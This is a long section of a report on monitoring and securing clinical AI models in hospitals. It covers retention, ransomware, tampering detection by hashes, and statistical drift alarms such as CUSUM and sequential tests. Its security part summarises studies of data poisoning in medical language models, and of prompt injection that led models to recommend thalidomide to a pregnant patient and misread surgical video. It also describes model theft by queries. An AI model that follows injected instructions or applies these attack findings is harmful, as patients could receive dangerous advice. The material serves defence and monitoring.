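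Keeping data for a shorter time limits how many patients one leak can affect. A clinic that records 200 consultations a day holds 6,000 recordings if it deletes them after 30 days, but 73,000 if it keeps them for a year. However, predictions have to be kept until their outcomes are known. If a model predicts readmission within 30 days, the hospital has to keep the predictions for longer than that to check them against the outcomes. Deleting a recording also removes evidence that could show what an AI scribe left out.

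In local analysis, the hospital runs the calculations on its own servers and sends out only the results. This would protect against a leak at a supplier like Serviceaide, but not against an employee who misuses access, as at Henry Ford. Local analysis also requires staff that a small hospital may not have. The American College of Radiology's registry is a compromise because hospitals send it reports without patients' identities and investigate the mismatches themselves.

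For most hospitals, data minimisation and short retention seem the best place to start, because they reduce the harm from every route and need little new technology. Hospitals should keep access logs longer, because these contain less clinical detail than prompts or recordings and investigators may need older entries. Henry Ford's investigators had to look back to access from earlier in the year.

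## Security incidents

A security incident can threaten confidentiality (only permitted people can see the data), integrity (nobody has wrongly altered the data or the software) or availability (the system works when staff need it). An employee who uploads a spreadsheet of patients exposes their data, but the hospital's models keep working as before. Other incidents change what a model does or stop it altogether.

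An intruder who altered the laboratory results sent to COMPOSER would violate the integrity of the data and could cause nurses to miss a patient with sepsis. A single attack can threaten more than one of confidentiality, integrity and availability. DysruptionHub's *Park Dental Partners canceled appointments after cyberattack* (2026) reports that an August attack interrupted care at a dental company for a day and a half, and that the company later confirmed that patient data had been stolen.

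### Attacks on the systems around a model

Ransomware encrypts a computer's files and makes every system that relies on them unusable, so an attacker can disable a model without knowing that it exists. *Reported cyberattack disrupts care at Green Clinic in Louisiana* (DysruptionHub, 2026) describes an outage in which doctors lost access to patient records and appointment schedules, although the clinic had not publicly confirmed the cause. A model that read those records would have received no new data. The first sign would be a lost data feed, which looks like an ordinary network fault. Several unrelated feeds failing within minutes of each other would be more suspicious.

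Attackers also use stolen passwords and keys. Software has its own accounts, so an intruder who stole the key a model uses to query patient records would appear in the access log as the model. The Health Sector Coordinating Council, a coalition of health organisations that advises the US government on threats to the sector, recommends listing all such accounts and giving each one only the access it needs in its *Health Industry AI Cyber Governance Framework Implementation Guide* (2026). If a model's account has only ever connected from one server, a connection from anywhere else should raise an alarm.

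An attack on a supplier can reach many hospitals at once. *Cook Medical discloses cyber incident stemming from a scam* (Kelly, 2026) reports that an outsider gained access to some of the device maker's systems. Cook found no evidence that the outsider had obtained sensitive data, and said its operations were running normally. After such an incident, hospitals still need to ask whether the intruder could have reached the servers that build or update the software they use.

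None of these reports mentions an AI model. Serviceaide supplies AI software, but not for clinical care. Confirmed attacks on clinical models are much harder to find. They may be rare, or hospitals may lack the logs to recognise them.

Supplier notices are useful only if somebody matches them to the versions the hospital runs. Several products may depend on the same language model, so one notice can concern all of them. Notices alone are not enough, because suppliers leave some AI-specific risks unreported, according to the Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Health Sector Publishes Guide for Third-Party A.I. Cybersecurity* (2026).

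### Attacks on the model itself

Poisoning means planting false examples in the data a model learns from. A hospital that retrains its own model is exposed each time new records enter the training set. The hospital can compare a sample of training records with the original charts, then test each new version of the model on a fixed set of older cases. It should examine the results for each patient group separately, because the damage may be gradual and affect only some groups.

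An intruder could also alter a finished model. To detect this, the team can record a hash of the approved model file, a short code calculated from the file's contents. Practically any change to the file changes the hash, so recalculating the hash every day shows whether the file is still the approved one. The same check works for alert thresholds and other settings.

*Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* describes an attack that altered 1.1% of a language model's weights, the numbers it learns during training. The model then produced false biomedical facts but performed as well as before on other biomedical tasks, so a general accuracy test could miss the tampering. A changed hash would reveal it immediately, but a hash can't reveal poisoning that happened before the hospital approved the model.

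Attackers can manipulate a model's inputs without altering the model itself. They might change a laboratory value, or make changes to a scan that are too small for a radiologist to notice. The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) recommends verifying that nobody has modified incoming data and checking that values fall within safe limits. It also notes that a check for modification doesn't show whether the data are valid. An intruder who controlled the laboratory's analyser could make it send a false result within the normal range, which would pass both checks.

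Language models are open to prompt injection, in which a model treats part of its input as instructions when it should treat it as data. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* distinguishes direct injection, through the user's own prompt, from indirect injection. In an indirect attack, the instructions are hidden in something the model reads, such as a referral letter or an image. These attacks are hard to prevent because hospitals can't simply refuse outside documents. For tools that retrieve documents or act on their own, the review *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* describes indirect injection as often a more pressing risk than poisoning.

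The danger is greater with agents, AI systems that can use tools to open records, send messages or place orders. A clinician can ignore a chatbot's bad answer, but an agent may complete several harmful actions before anyone notices. The Health Sector Coordinating Council wants hospitals to log every action an agent takes, the data involved, what triggered the action and who authorised the agent's work. If an agent meant only to draft notes tries to change a prescription, the software should block the attempt and raise an alarm.

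Someone can steal a model by sending it many queries and training a copy on the answers. The signs are an unusually large number of queries, or a long series in which one value changes slightly each time. Limits on the number of queries slow the theft, although a thief could spread the queries over several accounts.

Most of these signals also have innocent explanations:

| Attack | What to monitor | Innocent explanation |
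|---|---|---|
| Ransomware | Lost data feeds, many files changing at once | Network failure, planned maintenance |
| Stolen credentials | Log-ins from new places, requests for records outside an account's normal work | New staff duties, a moved server |
| Compromised supplier | Supplier notices, version changes without a notice | An update the supplier forgot to announce |
| Poisoned training data | Training records that differ from the charts, worse results for one group after retraining | Corrected records, a real change in patients |
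| Altered model | Hashes of model files and settings | An approved change that nobody logged |
| Manipulated inputs | Impossible values, differences between the source and the copy the model received | Unit conversion, image compression |
| Hidden instructions | Commands in documents, answers unrelated to the task, unexpected tool use | Instructions meant for a human reader |
| Theft by queries | Query volume and systematic variation | Software testing, research |

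### Experiments on medical language models

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on a public dataset widely used to train language models, replacing 0.001% of the training text with medical misinformation. If all the documents were the same length, a reviewer who read 1,000 at random would have about a 1% chance of finding a false one.

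According to the summary in *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, harmful answers to adversarial prompts rose by 4.8%, while scores on standard language benchmarks did not change. A hospital that relied on those benchmarks would not have detected this modest increase. Alber and colleagues also built a filter that compares a model's statements with a database of known medical relationships. It caught 92% of the harmful content with a positive predictive value of 81%, which would be lower where harmful statements are rarer.

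Prompt injection had a much larger effect in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025). The researchers ran 12 simulated patient conversations three times with each of three small commercial models, both with and without injected instructions. The models made the unsafe recommendation the attacker wanted in 102 of 108 conversations (94%) with the instructions, compared with 4 of 108 without them. In 69% of the attacked conversations, the model was still giving the unsafe advice two turns later, after the patient had asked about safety.

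Lee and colleagues then tested three larger models in October 2025, using a conversation in which a pregnant patient asks about nausea. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, in all five runs with the attack, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did so in four of five. None recommended it without the attack. Five runs are too few to rank the models, since four out of five is consistent with a true rate from about 30% to nearly 100%.

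The attack in these three tests altered the patient's message before it reached the model. A hospital could look for this by comparing what the patient typed with what the model received. This would need a trustworthy copy of the original message, which may not exist if the patient's browser is compromised.

*Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) tested four models that interpret video. The tests used 100 short clips and eight kinds of task, such as detecting bleeding or a surgical sponge. The table gives the share of correct answers.

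| Model | No attack | Misleading text in the prompt | Misleading text throughout the video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% | 45% | 50% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74% | 26% | 22% |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | 70% | 21% | 16% |
| o4-mini-high | 65% | 21% | 24% |

Brief attacks did less harm. When the misleading text appeared only near the start or end of the video, Gemini 2.5 Pro was still right in 71% to 73% of cases. Its answers sometimes included a warning that markings in the video were inconsistent. A hospital should log these warnings, because they may be the earliest sign of an attack. Asking the models to reason step by step was not a dependable defence. In a test on bleeding, it raised Qwen's accuracy under attack from 42% to 67% but lowered o4-mini-high's from 50% to 37%.

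Gemini 2.5 Pro lost less accuracy than its predecessor, so newer models may be harder to mislead. But it still lost much of its accuracy, and suppliers have since released newer models than any in these two studies, so a hospital needs to repeat such tests on the version it uses. Both studies also assumed that the attacker already had access to the text or video, so they show how much damage an attack could do but not how likely one is.

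### When a model's scores shift overnight

Suppose a model checks 200 head scans a day for bleeding and normally flags about ten, but one day it flags 26. A new scanner, a software update, a change in patients or an attack could cause such a jump, which would almost never happen by chance.

The team can start by separating the results by scanner:

| Scanner | Scans | Usual flags | Tuesday's flags |
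|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 4 | 20 |
| B | 70 | 3 or 4 | 4 |
| C | 50 | 2 or 3 | 2 |

Almost the whole increase comes from scanner A. A fault in the model itself would probably have affected all three scanners. If an engineer recorded a new image setting on scanner A on Monday night, that change is a likely explanation. However, if scanner A serves the emergency department, a serious road accident could also have brought in more patients with bleeding.

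Next, the team can run last week's scans through the model again. If the scores are the same as before, the model probably hasn't changed and the new inputs are responsible. If the scores differ, somebody has changed the model, its settings or the software that prepares the images. This test requires stored scans and scores that an intruder could not have edited.

The team can also compare Tuesday's images as stored on the scanner with the copies the model received. Together, the checks point to different causes:

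| Cause | Last week's scans, run again | Scanner's images and model's copies | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New scanner or setting | Same scores | Match | The shift starts with a logged change on one machine |
| Software update | Different scores | Usually match | The new version matches a supplier notice, and all scanners are affected |
| Change in patients | Same scores | Match | Radiologists also report more bleeding |
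| Altered model | Different scores | Match | The hash matches no approved version, and nobody can account for the change |
| Altered images | Same scores | Differ | The security log shows an unfamiliar account or connection |

No single row is conclusive. Image compression can cause harmless differences between two copies, and an update can arrive without a notice. An attacker who had compromised the supplier could send a harmful change as an official update with a notice, so the team should test even an announced version on its own cases. If an attacker altered the images on the scanner itself, the two copies would match, and the incident would look like a new setting.

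A gradual attack is harder to recognise because it can look exactly like drift. The council's guide gives a fall in a sepsis model's sensitivity from 0.85 to 0.60 as an example of model failure. Its example of data poisoning is a corrupted laboratory feed that makes a diagnostic model less accurate. A corrupted feed could easily cause the sepsis model's decline too, and somebody who looked only at sensitivity could not tell whether the cause was poisoning or drift.

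Security and clinical teams need to see each other's logs. The security team might notice an unfamiliar log-in at 2:10 a.m. but find no stolen files, while the clinical team might see the model's scores jump at 2:15 a.m. and suspect the scanner. Either event alone could seem minor, but together they warrant an urgent investigation. The computers' clocks must agree, or the order of events will be unclear.

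Times, software versions, account names and daily score counts would be enough for a first comparison, without any patient records. Finding staff to review this data may be harder. Geller (2026) reports in *Healthcare firms fail to monitor AI tools* that security teams are stretched too thin to monitor all the new technology their organisations adopt.

While the cause is unknown, the team should save the model's files, settings and logs before anyone restarts or retrains it, because a routine repair could destroy the evidence. It should also list every patient the model has scored since its scores began to shift. If the scores changed at 2 a.m. on Tuesday and the hospital stopped using them at noon on Wednesday, about 280 scans may need to be reviewed again. That includes scans the model did not flag, since an attack could have made it miss real bleeding as well as report bleeding that wasn't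 there.

### Working without the model

A hospital needs a way to continue care when a model or its inputs go down, whatever the cause. Park Dental's disruption lasted a day and a half. In that time, the two San Diego emergency departments that use COMPOSER see about 11 patients with sepsis, and the model would normally flag about nine of them.

The screen should show that no score is available, because an old score or a blank space could reassure a nurse. Staff then need another method, such as checking every patient's temperature, pulse, breathing and blood pressure at fixed times. This method must not depend on the system that failed, so a written procedure telling nurses to look up laboratory results would have been of little use at Green Clinic.

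The Health Sector Coordinating Council recommends that hospitals work out what would happen if each AI system were unavailable for an hour, a day, three days or a week. It also recommends that they test their manual procedures at least once a year and plan for several systems failing at the same time. Practice matters because staff who rely on a model can lose the skill to work without it. If the system is an agent, the hospital also needs a way to stop it partway through a task and find out which steps it has completed.

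Before the model returns to use, the council expects the hospital to fix the cause, test the model on its original benchmark and on data from the period of the incident, and check whether affected patients need follow-up. A model that passes only the original benchmark might still fail on the inputs that caused the incident.

The outage should appear separately in the performance figures. In a 30-day month with 226 septic patients, COMPOSER would flag about 181, a sensitivity of 80%. If an outage prevented nine of those flags, sensitivity for the month would be 76%. The lower figure measures the protection patients received, but the model would not need retraining, because its sensitivity while running would still be 80%.

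### US device rules and sector guidance

In December 2022, Congress enacted Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which sets cybersecurity requirements for medical devices (Morgan Lewis, *From Vulnerability to Violation*, 2025). It applies to "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet and have features that could be vulnerable to attack. The FDA interprets this definition broadly. Even a USB port can count as the ability to connect, whether or not the manufacturer intended that use.

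A manufacturer seeking permission to sell such a device must give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after release. It must provide updates on a reasonable regular cycle and fix critical vulnerabilities that could cause uncontrolled risks as soon as possible. It must also supply a software bill of materials, which lists the components in the device's software. When researchers discover a flaw in one component, a hospital with this list can check which of its devices contain that component.

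The FDA's current guidance dates from 3 February 2026 and replaced a version from June 2025. Its recommendations are not binding, unlike the law. It recommends that manufacturers log configuration changes, log-in attempts and unusual network traffic, and store those logs outside the device. It also recommends that they specify to what extent each part of a device can keep working when it loses its connection. A hospital can request these details before buying a device, since they determine what its security team will be able to see.

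These duties fall on whoever submits the device to the FDA, so they don't cover a tool that a hospital builds for itself and doesn't submit, or a general chatbot that staff use for paperwork. The software list can also miss a poisoned model, because the software it runs on may have no flaws.

The council's guide tries to fill this gap with an AI bill of materials, which lists the underlying model, the companies that host it and a summary of where the data used to adapt it came from. The guide also proposes contracts that require suppliers to report security breaches within 72 hours. The same limit would apply to poisoned or compromised models where the law or the contract requires notice. Suppliers would have 30 days to report a change in the company that provides the underlying model. Thirty days seems too long for a clinical tool, although the guide separately asks for advance notice of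 important changes in a model's behavior.

The guide often uses the word "must", but hospitals are not required to follow it. Small hospitals can realistically follow its advice to rely on a supplier's independent test reports and concentrate their own testing on the connections to local systems. Hughes (2026), in *CHAI creates work group to counter frontier AI model cybersecurity risks*, reports that the Coalition for Health AI plans playbooks to help health organisations defend against the most powerful AI models and use them for their own protection.

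## Deciding when a change should raise an alarm

If a model file no longer matches its approved hash, it has certainly changed, but a monthly rise or fall in the model's PPV can be due to chance. A control chart helps a team tell ordinary variation from a change that needs an explanation. The team plots each month's result against limits calculated from the baseline, and a result outside the limits raises an alarm.

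Suppose a model sends 200 alerts a month and has a baseline PPV of 20%. The standard error, which measures how much the monthly PPV varies by chance, is √(0.20 × 0.80 ÷ 200), or 2.83 percentage points. Most charts put the limits three standard errors from the baseline, so the lower limit here is 20 − 3 × 2.83, or about 11.5%. If nothing has changed, the PPV will fall below that limit about once every 60 years.

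Such a strict limit makes detection slow. If the true PPV falls to 15%, only about one monthly result in twelve will be below 11.5%, so the team would have about a 40% chance of an alarm in the first six months. A limit of two standard errors, or 14.3%, would raise the chance of detection to about 40% in a single month, but it would also produce a false alarm about every four years. That rate may be tolerable for one chart, but a hospital with hundreds of charts would get several false alarms a month. Some teams add rules, such as an alarm after several results in a row on the same side of the baseline. JMP's *CUSUM and EWMA Control Charts*, a guide from a maker of statistics software, warns that such rules speed up detection but greatly increase false alarms.

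### Adding up small shortfalls

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart carries evidence over from one month to the next. To detect a fall, the team updates a running sum *S*:

*S*(this month) = max(0, *S*(last month) + baseline − result − *k*).

The system raises an alarm when the sum, *S*, exceeds a limit, *h*. Subtracting the allowance, *k*, each month keeps small chance shortfalls from adding up. Because the sum can't go below zero, a long run of good months doesn't make a later fall slower to detect. Teams usually set *k* to half the change they want to detect.

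In this example, *k* is 1.4 percentage points (half a standard error) and *h* is 14.1 (five standard errors). The true PPV drops from 20% to 15% at the start of month 3.

| Month | PPV | 20 − PPV − 1.4 | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | −2.4 | 0 |
| 2 | 19% | −0.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 16% | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 14% | 4.6 | 7.2 |
| 5 | 17% | 1.6 | 8.8 |
| 6 | 15% | 3.6 | 12.4 |
| 7 | 13% | 5.6 | 18.0 |

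The sum passes 14.1 in month 7, the fifth month of the decline. No single result is below 11.5%, so the control chart would not raise an alarm.

*XCHART Statement*, a manual page for the SAS statistics software, lists the average time a CUSUM chart takes to signal. The next table uses those figures, with some interpolation, and assumes that monthly results are independent and roughly follow a bell curve.

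| True PPV | Average months to an alarm, control chart | Average months to an alarm, CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (no change) | 740 | 930 |
| 17% | 50 | 10 |
| 15% | 12 | 5 |
| 9% | 1 | 2 |

CUSUM detects small lasting falls much sooner than the control chart, with no more false alarms. The control chart is quicker only when performance collapses, so it makes sense to run both. The CUSUM rule for falls in Dolin and colleagues' appendix contains a misprint, so it is worth checking the signs before programming it. As written, the sum would drift towards an alarm while the PPV held steady and return to zero after a large fall.

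The method also works on daily imaging data. In *Detecting Performance Drift in AI Models for Medical Image Analysis*, Prathapan, Samala and colleagues (2026) applied it to a breast cancer detection model. When the model's rate of negative results shifted by 1.5 standard deviations, CUSUM detected the change in five days on average, with 293 days between false alarms. Theory predicts similar figures for a slightly lower limit than the one above, so the study mostly confirms the theory on real images. It tested only abrupt changes. Prathapan has also presented AIM-CU, a tool that calculates the chart's settings and the expected delay from the false-alarm rate a team will accept.

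A change in the patients can raise the sum even if the model is working as before. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes a risk-adjusted version for chest X-ray products, which accounts for each patient's age and sex and has separate limits for reporting too many findings and too few. Other differences between patients could still cause an alarm. The study lost part of its evidence because the platform deleted raw data after 30 days and the researchers extracted the second site's data too late. A hospital that keeps data only briefly to protect privacy needs to save what an investigation would require as soon as an alarm goes off.

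Long-run averages can hide the kind of lasting change that CUSUM detects. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes a Mayo Clinic model that outlines arteries in the head and neck on CT scans. Its monthly rate of technical failures rose through much of 2024, but the running average stayed below 5%. Staff reported individual failures, but each one looked different. Only the annual review traced them to large images with thin slices, mostly from new scanners. Specialists took a median of 44 minutes to prepare a case without the model's outline, compared with 19 minutes with it. A CUSUM chart of the failure rate would probably have raised an alarm well before the review.

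### Calibration, one patient at a time

A monthly PPV does not measure calibration, such as whether about 40% of patients with a predicted risk of 40% still go on to have the outcome. In their Veterans Affairs study, Davis and colleagues monitored calibration with two linked methods that update as each outcome arrives. Vanderbilt University Medical Center (2020), where the team developed the methods, presents the system as an alternative to updating models on fixed schedules, which can be inefficient and sometimes harmful.

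The first method is a dynamic calibration curve, which estimates the current event rate for each predicted risk:

log-odds of the event = *a* + *b* × log-odds of the predicted risk.

If *a* is 0 and *b* is 1, the predictions are accurate as they stand. After each outcome, the software adjusts *a* and *b* slightly towards what happened. For example, if a patient with a predicted risk of 40% doesn't have the event, a step size of 0.05 moves the curve's estimate for such patients from 40% to about 39.4%. If the true event rate among these patients has fallen to 30%, the curve will gradually move there. The software varies the step size so that the curve can follow a real change without jumping after every patient.

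The gap between the prediction and the curve is the calibration error, which would now be ten points for a predicted risk of 40%. The second method, adaptive windowing (Adwin), looks for a change in these errors. It keeps a window of recent errors and compares the older part with the newer part, trying different dividing points. Suppose the window holds 1,000 patients, and the average error is two points for the first 700 and six for the last 300. If that difference is larger than chance would plausibly produce, Adwin discards the older part and raises an alarm. Davis and colleagues used a one-sided version, which ignores improvements.

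The remaining window also gives the team recent data for updating the model. In simulations, these windows consisted mostly of patients seen after the drift began. In the Veterans Affairs data, the detector prompted updates to all three surgical models in 2014, the first year of monitoring, and two more updates to the readmission model in 2020, when the pandemic disrupted outcome rates.

CUSUM is good at detecting small, gradual shifts. Adwin is based on windows, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* notes that such methods tend to be worse at detecting these shifts. Both calibration methods need labels, and a curve fitted to all patients can miss a change in a small subgroup.

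### The case for formal tests

Dolin and colleagues want hospitals to replace occasional manual checks with statistical tests whose error rates they know. They cite a review that found a plan for monitoring after release in only 9% of FDA-registered AI tools. Their argument has four premises:

1. Input change and performance loss are different things, and either can happen without the other. Each therefore needs its own test. The test for performance starts from the assumption that *M*(baseline) − *M*(now) ≤ τ, where *M* is a performance measure and τ is a margin.
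2. Any decision based on a sample can produce a false alarm or miss a real change. The team should know how often its test will do each.
3. The margin should be the smallest loss that matters clinically, which may be much larger than the smallest loss a test can detect.
4. Labels are scarce, so the tests have to use them efficiently, for instance by choosing which patients to label.

The first premise is well supported: the Stanford model that predicts genetic test results, for example, kept a similar AUROC despite changed inputs.

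The third and fourth premises are in tension. Suppose the PPV has fallen from a well-established 20% to 10%, and the team wants a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection. The team needs about 80 labelled alerts to show that the PPV has fallen at all, and about 280 to show that it has fallen by more than five percentage points. A team that can label only a few alerts must accept a smaller margin, a higher error rate or a longer wait.

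Dolin and colleagues also describe a test against a fixed minimum, which protects against a baseline that gradually falls. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) recommends recalculating statistical baselines and alarm thresholds regularly, for example monthly or quarterly, and after major changes to a system. This keeps the limits relevant, but it can also hide a slow decline. If a hospital used each year's results as the next year's baseline, with a margin of five points, the PPV could fall from 20% to 16% and then to 12% without an alarm. A fixed minimum of 15% would trigger an alarm when the PPV reached 12%.

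Hospital data often violate the assumptions behind these tests. Dolin and colleagues assume that patients within each period are independent, and leave dependence over time to future work. But the same patient may set off several alerts, and an outbreak can affect a whole ward. Suppose the 200 monthly alerts come from 100 patients, and each patient's two alerts are either both right or both wrong. The standard error is then 4 percentage points instead of 2.8, and the 11.5% limit produces a false alarm about every five years instead of every 60. Counting each patient once solves this problem. To allow for outbreaks and seasons, the team can base its limits on the month-to-month variation it has seen.

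Dolin and colleagues criticise a rival approach, conformal prediction, for assuming that the order of the data doesn't matter. But their own permutation tests, which shuffle patients between the old and new periods, assume much the same thing. They also describe control charts and CUSUM as heuristics rather than rigorous tests. This distinction seems too sharp, because a CUSUM chart's false-alarm rate follows from assumptions no stronger than those of an ordinary t-test.

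They have better reasons to reject continual learning, in which a model updates itself as data arrive. This approach needs frequent labels, can fit the model to random variation and leaves no stable version to investigate when something goes wrong.

A statistically significant change can be clinically trivial. With 100,000 alerts in each period, a fall in PPV from 20% to 19.5% would be significant at the 1% level, although no nurse would notice it. The margin solves this in principle, but somebody has to choose it. Davis and colleagues say in their 2022 paper on open questions that researchers have yet to settle what counts as clinically acceptable performance. They add that drift is most likely to matter near the threshold for a decision. If staff act on any risk above 10%, a patient whose predicted risk drifts from 12% to 8% gets no alert, whereas a drift from 60% to 70% may change nothing.

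Even a large change may not mean that the model has become worse. The same paper describes a Vanderbilt model that predicts suicidal thoughts or attempts. In its first year, staff had to screen a median of 19 flagged patients to find one true case. After a jump in February 2021, the median was 136. The hospital had started using the model on a much broader group of patients, and among the original group the median was still 22. Any sensible test would rightly have raised an alarm, because screening 136 people for each case may not be worthwhile, but retraining would have been the wrong first response.

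### Testing as often as the team likes

The 5% false-alarm rate of an ordinary statistical test applies to a single look at the data. A team that tests a new batch every month has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year (1 − 0.95¹²), even if nothing has changed.

Sequential tests account for repeated looks at the data. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes "anytime-valid" versions, whose error-rate guarantee holds however often the team looks and whenever it stops.

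One way to build such a test is as a series of bets against the claim that the PPV is still at least 20%. The team starts with an imaginary stake of 1. Each time an alert turns out to be wrong, it multiplies the stake by 0.85 ÷ 0.80, or 1.0625. Each time an alert is right, it multiplies the stake by 0.15 ÷ 0.20, or 0.75. These numbers compare a PPV of 15% with one of 20%. If the PPV really is 20%, the bets are fair:

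0.80 × 1.0625 + 0.20 × 0.75 = 1.

A stake of 1 in a fair game has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. So the team can check after every alert and raise an alarm if the stake reaches 20, and the chance of a false alarm will stay at or below 5% however long the test runs. If the PPV is 15% from the start, the stake takes about 360 alerts to reach 20, or a little under two months.

The method is much slower to detect a fall that comes later. After a year at a PPV of 20%, the stake would typically have shrunk to less than a billionth of its starting value, and the team would need about 15 months after a fall to 15% to win it back. Restarting the test regularly avoids this, and CUSUM does something similar by never letting its sum go below zero. Either way, the team gives up the lifetime guarantee, because a test that restarts forever will eventually raise a false alarm. For a model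 that may run for years, a known average time between false alarms is probably more useful. A sequential test suits a question with a clear starting point, such as whether last night's update made the model worse.

Guaranteeing a limit on false alarms can also make a test too cautious. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) presents a sequential alarm, with such a limit, for models that adjust themselves during use. It needs no labels for new cases. The paper acknowledges that the alarm can be slow to respond to real harm because it uses a cautious estimate of an already cautious estimate of the error rate.

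### Twelve hundred tests a month

Suppose a hospital runs 20 models and each month tests ten measures for each model in six patient groups. At the 5% significance level, about 60 of those 1,200 tests would raise an alarm even if nothing had changed. That averages two false alarms a day, and staff would soon start to ignore the alarms.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so that the chance of any false alarm in the month is at most 5%. The next table shows how much harder this makes it to detect a real change, using the earlier example of a PPV that falls from 20% to 15%.

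| Rule for each test | False alarms a month if nothing has changed | Chance of detecting the fall in a given month |
|---|---|---|
| 5% level | 60 | 55% |
| Three standard errors below baseline | 1.6 | 8% |
| Bonferroni | 0.05 | Under 1% |

A less strict option is to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the month's 1,200 p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a threshold, which is its rank divided by 1,200 and multiplied by the share of false alarms the team will accept. With an accepted share of 10%, the 20th smallest p-value must be below about 0.0017. If it is the last to pass, the team investigates the 20 results with the smallest p-values and can expect at most about two to be false alarms. The procedure works well when many things have changed, but it is almost as strict as Bonferroni when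 only one has. Dolin and colleagues recommend newer versions, SAFFRON and e-BH, that suit tests arriving every month.

Running fewer tests helps more than any of these corrections. If the hospital chose one main measure for each model and put it on a CUSUM chart with the settings above, the 20 charts together would produce a false alarm about once every four years. Staff could still look at the other 1,180 results when investigating an alarm or during scheduled reviews. The software should also group alarms that start together, since one failed laboratory feed could set off dozens.

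### Setting limits by the harm they allow

Multiplying the extra harm in each period by the average time to detection gives an estimate of the harm to patients before a chart signals. This is more useful than the false-alarm rate, which measures only how often a team will investigate a problem that doesn't exist. The two San Diego departments see about 226 patients with sepsis a month. If COMPOSER's sensitivity fell from 80% to 70%, it would miss about 23 more every month. A monthly CUSUM chart with the same settings as before would take a little over two months on average to signal, and the model would miss about 49 extra patients in that time.

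Plotting the results weekly would halve that, to just under five weeks and about 24 extra missed patients, and would still produce a false alarm only once in 18 years. Both figures leave out the wait for labels. A clinical committee can discuss whether 24 missed patients is acceptable much more easily than choose a value for *h*.

By the same reasoning, different measures need different limits. At 200 alerts a month, a ten-point fall in PPV means 20 more unnecessary interruptions for nurses, which is less dangerous than 23 missed cases of sepsis. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, a study of a model used across the Veterans Health Administration, suggests that regulators could set standards for acceptable drift. A national standard might serve as a minimum, but it could not reflect how each hospital uses its model.

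*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* wants riskier systems to have more frequent and more detailed monitoring. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) recommends weekly or monthly reviews, with extra ones after an incident, a sudden shift or a software update. Combining these ideas gives four tiers:

| How soon staff should look | Evidence needed | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | One confirmed event | Patient data sent to an outsider, a model file altered without approval, scores attached to the wrong patients |
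| The same day | One result far outside its limits | A busy model stops running, the number of alerts doubles overnight |
| At the weekly or monthly review | Results added up over time | Falling PPV or sensitivity, growing calibration error |
| At the yearly review | A year of pooled data | Gaps between small patient groups, rare failures with a common cause |

Mayo's radiology team works in a similar way. Cook and colleagues describe daily automatic emails about technical failures, weekly dashboards and control charts, and a full yearly review of each of the team's 17 models. Before the team expanded this monitoring in 2024, radiologists were often the first to report missing results.

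### Alarms after a single case

Guan and colleagues distinguish "soft" failures, in which performance declines gradually, from "hard" failures, in which a single abnormal input can cause a confident and harmful error. This distinction helps teams decide how much evidence to require before raising an alarm. One wrong sepsis alert is not enough, because most sepsis alerts are wrong even when the model works as expected. A single confirmed data leak is enough, because no leaks are acceptable, the harm has already happened, and the team would learn little from a second case.

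Waiting for such events to accumulate would be dangerous. Suppose a fault attaches the wrong patient's chart to one summary in 10,000, and the hospital produces 1,000 summaries a week. Even if the team noticed every case, it would see only about one every ten weeks. An alarm that required five cases would take almost a year to go off.

The rule applies to confirmed events. An access-log filter with a PPV of 7% produces mostly innocent matches, so a person needs to check each one quickly before it becomes an urgent alarm. A changed model file should raise an immediate alarm, even though the cause may be an approved update that nobody logged, because the team can usually check this in minutes and tampering could affect every patient the model scores.

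Whether one week's count is enough to raise an alarm depends on how often the model normally runs. Two of Mayo's models, one that maps nerve pathways in the brain and one that outlines the prostate, suddenly stopped running. Somebody had changed the label on the brain scans, and a change in the hospital's systems had cut off the prostate scans. These models average 29 and 32 runs a week, so a week with none is practically impossible by chance. Another of the 17 models averages three runs a week. If its scans arrive at random, it will have an empty week about 5% of the time, or two or three times a year. For that model, the team would do better to wait for a second empty week before raising an alarm.

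## Recalibrating, retraining, pausing or withdrawing a model

After an alarm, the right response could range from correcting a laboratory code to permanently removing the model. The table lists the options from mildest to most severe.

| Response | Finding that justifies it | Check before normal use resumes |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Any alarm whose cause is unknown | Evidence for a cause, or new results back within limits |
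| Repair the feed | Missing, late or mistranslated inputs | Correct values for known test patients, new scores for those affected |
| Change the threshold | Sound predictions, but too many alerts or missed cases | Sensitivity, PPV and alerts per ward at the new threshold |
| Recalibrate | Good ranking, but risks too high or low for reasons other than treatment | Calibration on later patients, overall and by group |
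| Retrain | Worse ranking, with sound and plentiful labels | A silent run beside the old model |
| Restrict to some patients | Acceptable performance only in certain groups or wards | Proof that the software excludes the others, and another method for their care |
| Pause | Possible serious harm that the team can't yet rule out | A repaired cause, tests on data from the faulty period, approval by a named person |
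| Withdraw | No update restores acceptable performance, or patients don't benefit | Working replacement care; any later return needs full validation |

A team may need to take these steps out of order. If scores may be reaching the wrong patients' charts, the team should pause the model before investigating. A slow fall in positive predictive value (PPV) usually leaves time to investigate while the model runs.

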